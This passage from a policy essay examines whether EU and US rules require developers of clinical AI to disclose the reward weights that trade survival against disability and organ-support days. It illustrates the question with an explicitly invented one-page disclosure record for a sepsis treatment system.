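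Annex IV also requires developers to record trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions they adopt to comply with the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. This clause covers a decision to give up some accuracy to make a system easier to oversee, but not a decision to weight the reward so that fewer days on a ventilator can offset lower survival. A regulator could argue that the broader wording about optimisation and design choices covers reward weights, but the text doesn't mention them. The documentation is for authorities and the bodies that assess products, not for patients.

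These duties don't yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

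Medical devices may never come under Annex IV. During the omnibus negotiations, members of the European Parliament considered removing devices from the Act's direct requirements. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would then be "high-risk" in name but have no meaningful high-risk obligations. Industry trade association MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the Council's preference for keeping both sets of rules prevailed.

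The dispute has moved to a revision of the EU's medical device laws. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the Commission's proposal would lift the Act's high-risk requirements for devices unless the Commission specifically reimposed them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026.

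### What American rules require

American hospitals are about to lose some of the information they receive about predictive software. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these, including who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks, data and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output and the uses it isn't meant for. A hospital could learn from these attributes that a tool predicts cost rather than illness, but not how a treatment system weighs survival against disability.

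The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets these rules, is repealing the requirement. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, and some parts on January 1, 2027, so in early December the duty formally remains in place, but only for a few more weeks. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and ended up removing 14, but it kept its plan to end the AI disclosures.

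Since 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had guidance encouraging companies to voluntarily submit evidence of which benefits and risks patients find acceptable, for example from a discrete choice experiment. The guidance concerns how the agency judges a device's benefits and risks, so a company could submit an excellent survey of patients and still train its software with weights that differ from the survey's results.

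None of these European or American rules explicitly requires a developer to state the exchange rate between two health outcomes. They also do not require the developer to name the people who chose it, test other rates or identify the patients who would do better under a different one.

### A record for a sepsis system

A record of these decisions could fit on one page. The system and all the figures below are invented.

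| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Suggests doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours; doctors decide |
| Goals | Survival, life without daily care, and less time on organ support |
| Weights | 100 points for being alive on day 90 without needing daily care, 60 for being alive but needing it, 0 for death; −0.2 for each day on organ support up to day 90; no discounting |
| In plain words | Five days on organ support are as bad as 1 percentage point of extra risk of death; needing daily care is 40% as bad as death |
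| Not counted | Pain, cost and relatives' time |
| Who chose | Five former patients, two relatives, three doctors and two nurses; nine voted for 60 points for survival with daily care, and three former patients wanted 80; the medical director approved the result |
| Rejected alternatives | Survival only, which ignored disability; a lactate term, which could reward a spike followed by a slow recovery |
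| Tests with other weights | 80 points for survival with daily care changed 4% of doses; no penalty for organ support changed 3%; a penalty of 0.5 changed 21% |
| Groups that lose | Compared with survival only, an estimated 6 more deaths per 1,000 patients over 80 (95% interval: 4 fewer to 16 more) |
| Behaviour | In 200 test cases, suggested too little treatment for the sickest patients; now gives no advice for them |
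| Changes | Version 1 gave at most 60 points for saving a person who already needed daily care; version 2 gives 100 if she returns to her earlier condition |
| Next review | June 1, 2027, or earlier if doctors reject over 30% of suggestions or the panel requests it |

A doctor can use the weights to check a recommendation. Suppose one plan lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points but adds 8 days on organ support, and no survivor would need daily care. The lower risk adds 2 points to the plan's score and the extra days subtract 1.6, so the system recommends the plan. If the penalty were 0.5 a day instead of 0.2, the extra days would subtract 4 points and the system would reject it.

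The record also shows that the hospital hasn't really settled how heavily to penalize days on organ support. Raising the penalty to 0.5 changes about a fifth of the doses, so the panel should ask more former patients how bad those days are. Until then, the system could show both doses whenever they differ.

Readers can also check the reward for obvious faults. Even after 90 days on organ support, a survivor scores at least 42 points (60 − 18), while a patient who dies scores at most 0. Under this reward, unlike the one in OVISS, a long stay that ends in death can never score higher than survival.

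The estimate for older patients is less certain. They more often need daily care after sepsis, so their survival earns fewer points on average. The estimate's interval includes no effect, but leaving the estimate out would hide a possible harm that the hospital should monitor. Version 2 fixes a clearer fault in version 1, which gave less weight to saving people who were already disabled.

### Would disclosure give away trade secrets?

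A company has less reason to hide its reward function's weights from competitors than to hide its code, data and training methods. A rival who learned that five days on organ support equal 1 percentage point of risk would still have to build the system. Patients would also benefit if other companies copied a good weight.

Disclosure could also vary by audience, with regulators receiving the full reward function, hospitals the weights and test results, and patients a plain summary. Testing with vignettes doesn't require access to the code, so it would work even if a company only let testers use its product.

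Gaming is a more serious concern when patients compete for treatment. After the United States changed its rules for donor hearts in 2018, doctors put more patients on temporary heart pumps, which gave those patients higher priority. Keeping the rules secret would reduce gaming, but it would also prevent patients from challenging them. Officials can often do better by choosing measures that are hard to manipulate and checking how hospitals use them.

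### Would anyone read it?

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed ending the AI disclosures, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Doctors on a busy ward are unlikely to study 31 attributes, and companies have to pay somebody to write them. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

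Research on food labels suggests that a label can work even if few people read it. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) pooled many studies and found that labelling reduced consumers' energy intake by about 7%. They found a much larger change in one ingredient, artificial trans fat, which manufacturers cut by about 64%, though other pressures may explain part of that cut. A company that had to publish its weights might likewise reconsider them before any doctor saw them.

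There is also some evidence from AI. Karen Boyd (2021) gave machine learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems, and those who also received a datasheet were better at noticing the problems. The study was small and looked at what engineers noticed, so it can't show whether documentation improves patient care.

Information about values can affect a regulator's decision. In 2015, the FDA approved an implant for obesity that had missed its main target for weight loss. The agency said it had considered a survey in which some patients accepted the risks of such a device in exchange for the likely weight loss. The survey was new evidence about patients, however, not a developer's account of its own choices.

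Researchers could test a record like the one above more directly. They could give some hospital purchasing committees the usual documents and others the same documents plus the one-page record, then compare which systems the committees chose and whether they asked for different weights. If the record made no difference, a shorter warning about one or two trade-offs might be better.

### False precision

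The penalty of 0.2 points came from a panel of 12 people. Another panel might have chosen 0.1 or 0.4, and some members might have answered differently a week later. Publishing the number could make this rough judgement look like a scientific result.

Values labels based on a few vignettes are also imprecise. Suppose a model puts autonomy first in 12 of 20 vignettes. Even if the vignettes were a random sample of real dilemmas, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. If the model did so in 120 of 200, the range would be about 53% to 67%. An average can also mislead, because a model might respect patients' refusals of surgery but ignore their wishes about cost.

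Omitting the number from the record wouldn't make the system less precise, since it would still use 0.2 for every patient. A developer could instead publish the range the panel found reasonable, such as three to ten days on organ support for each percentage point of risk, and mark every recommendation that depends on which value in that range is used.
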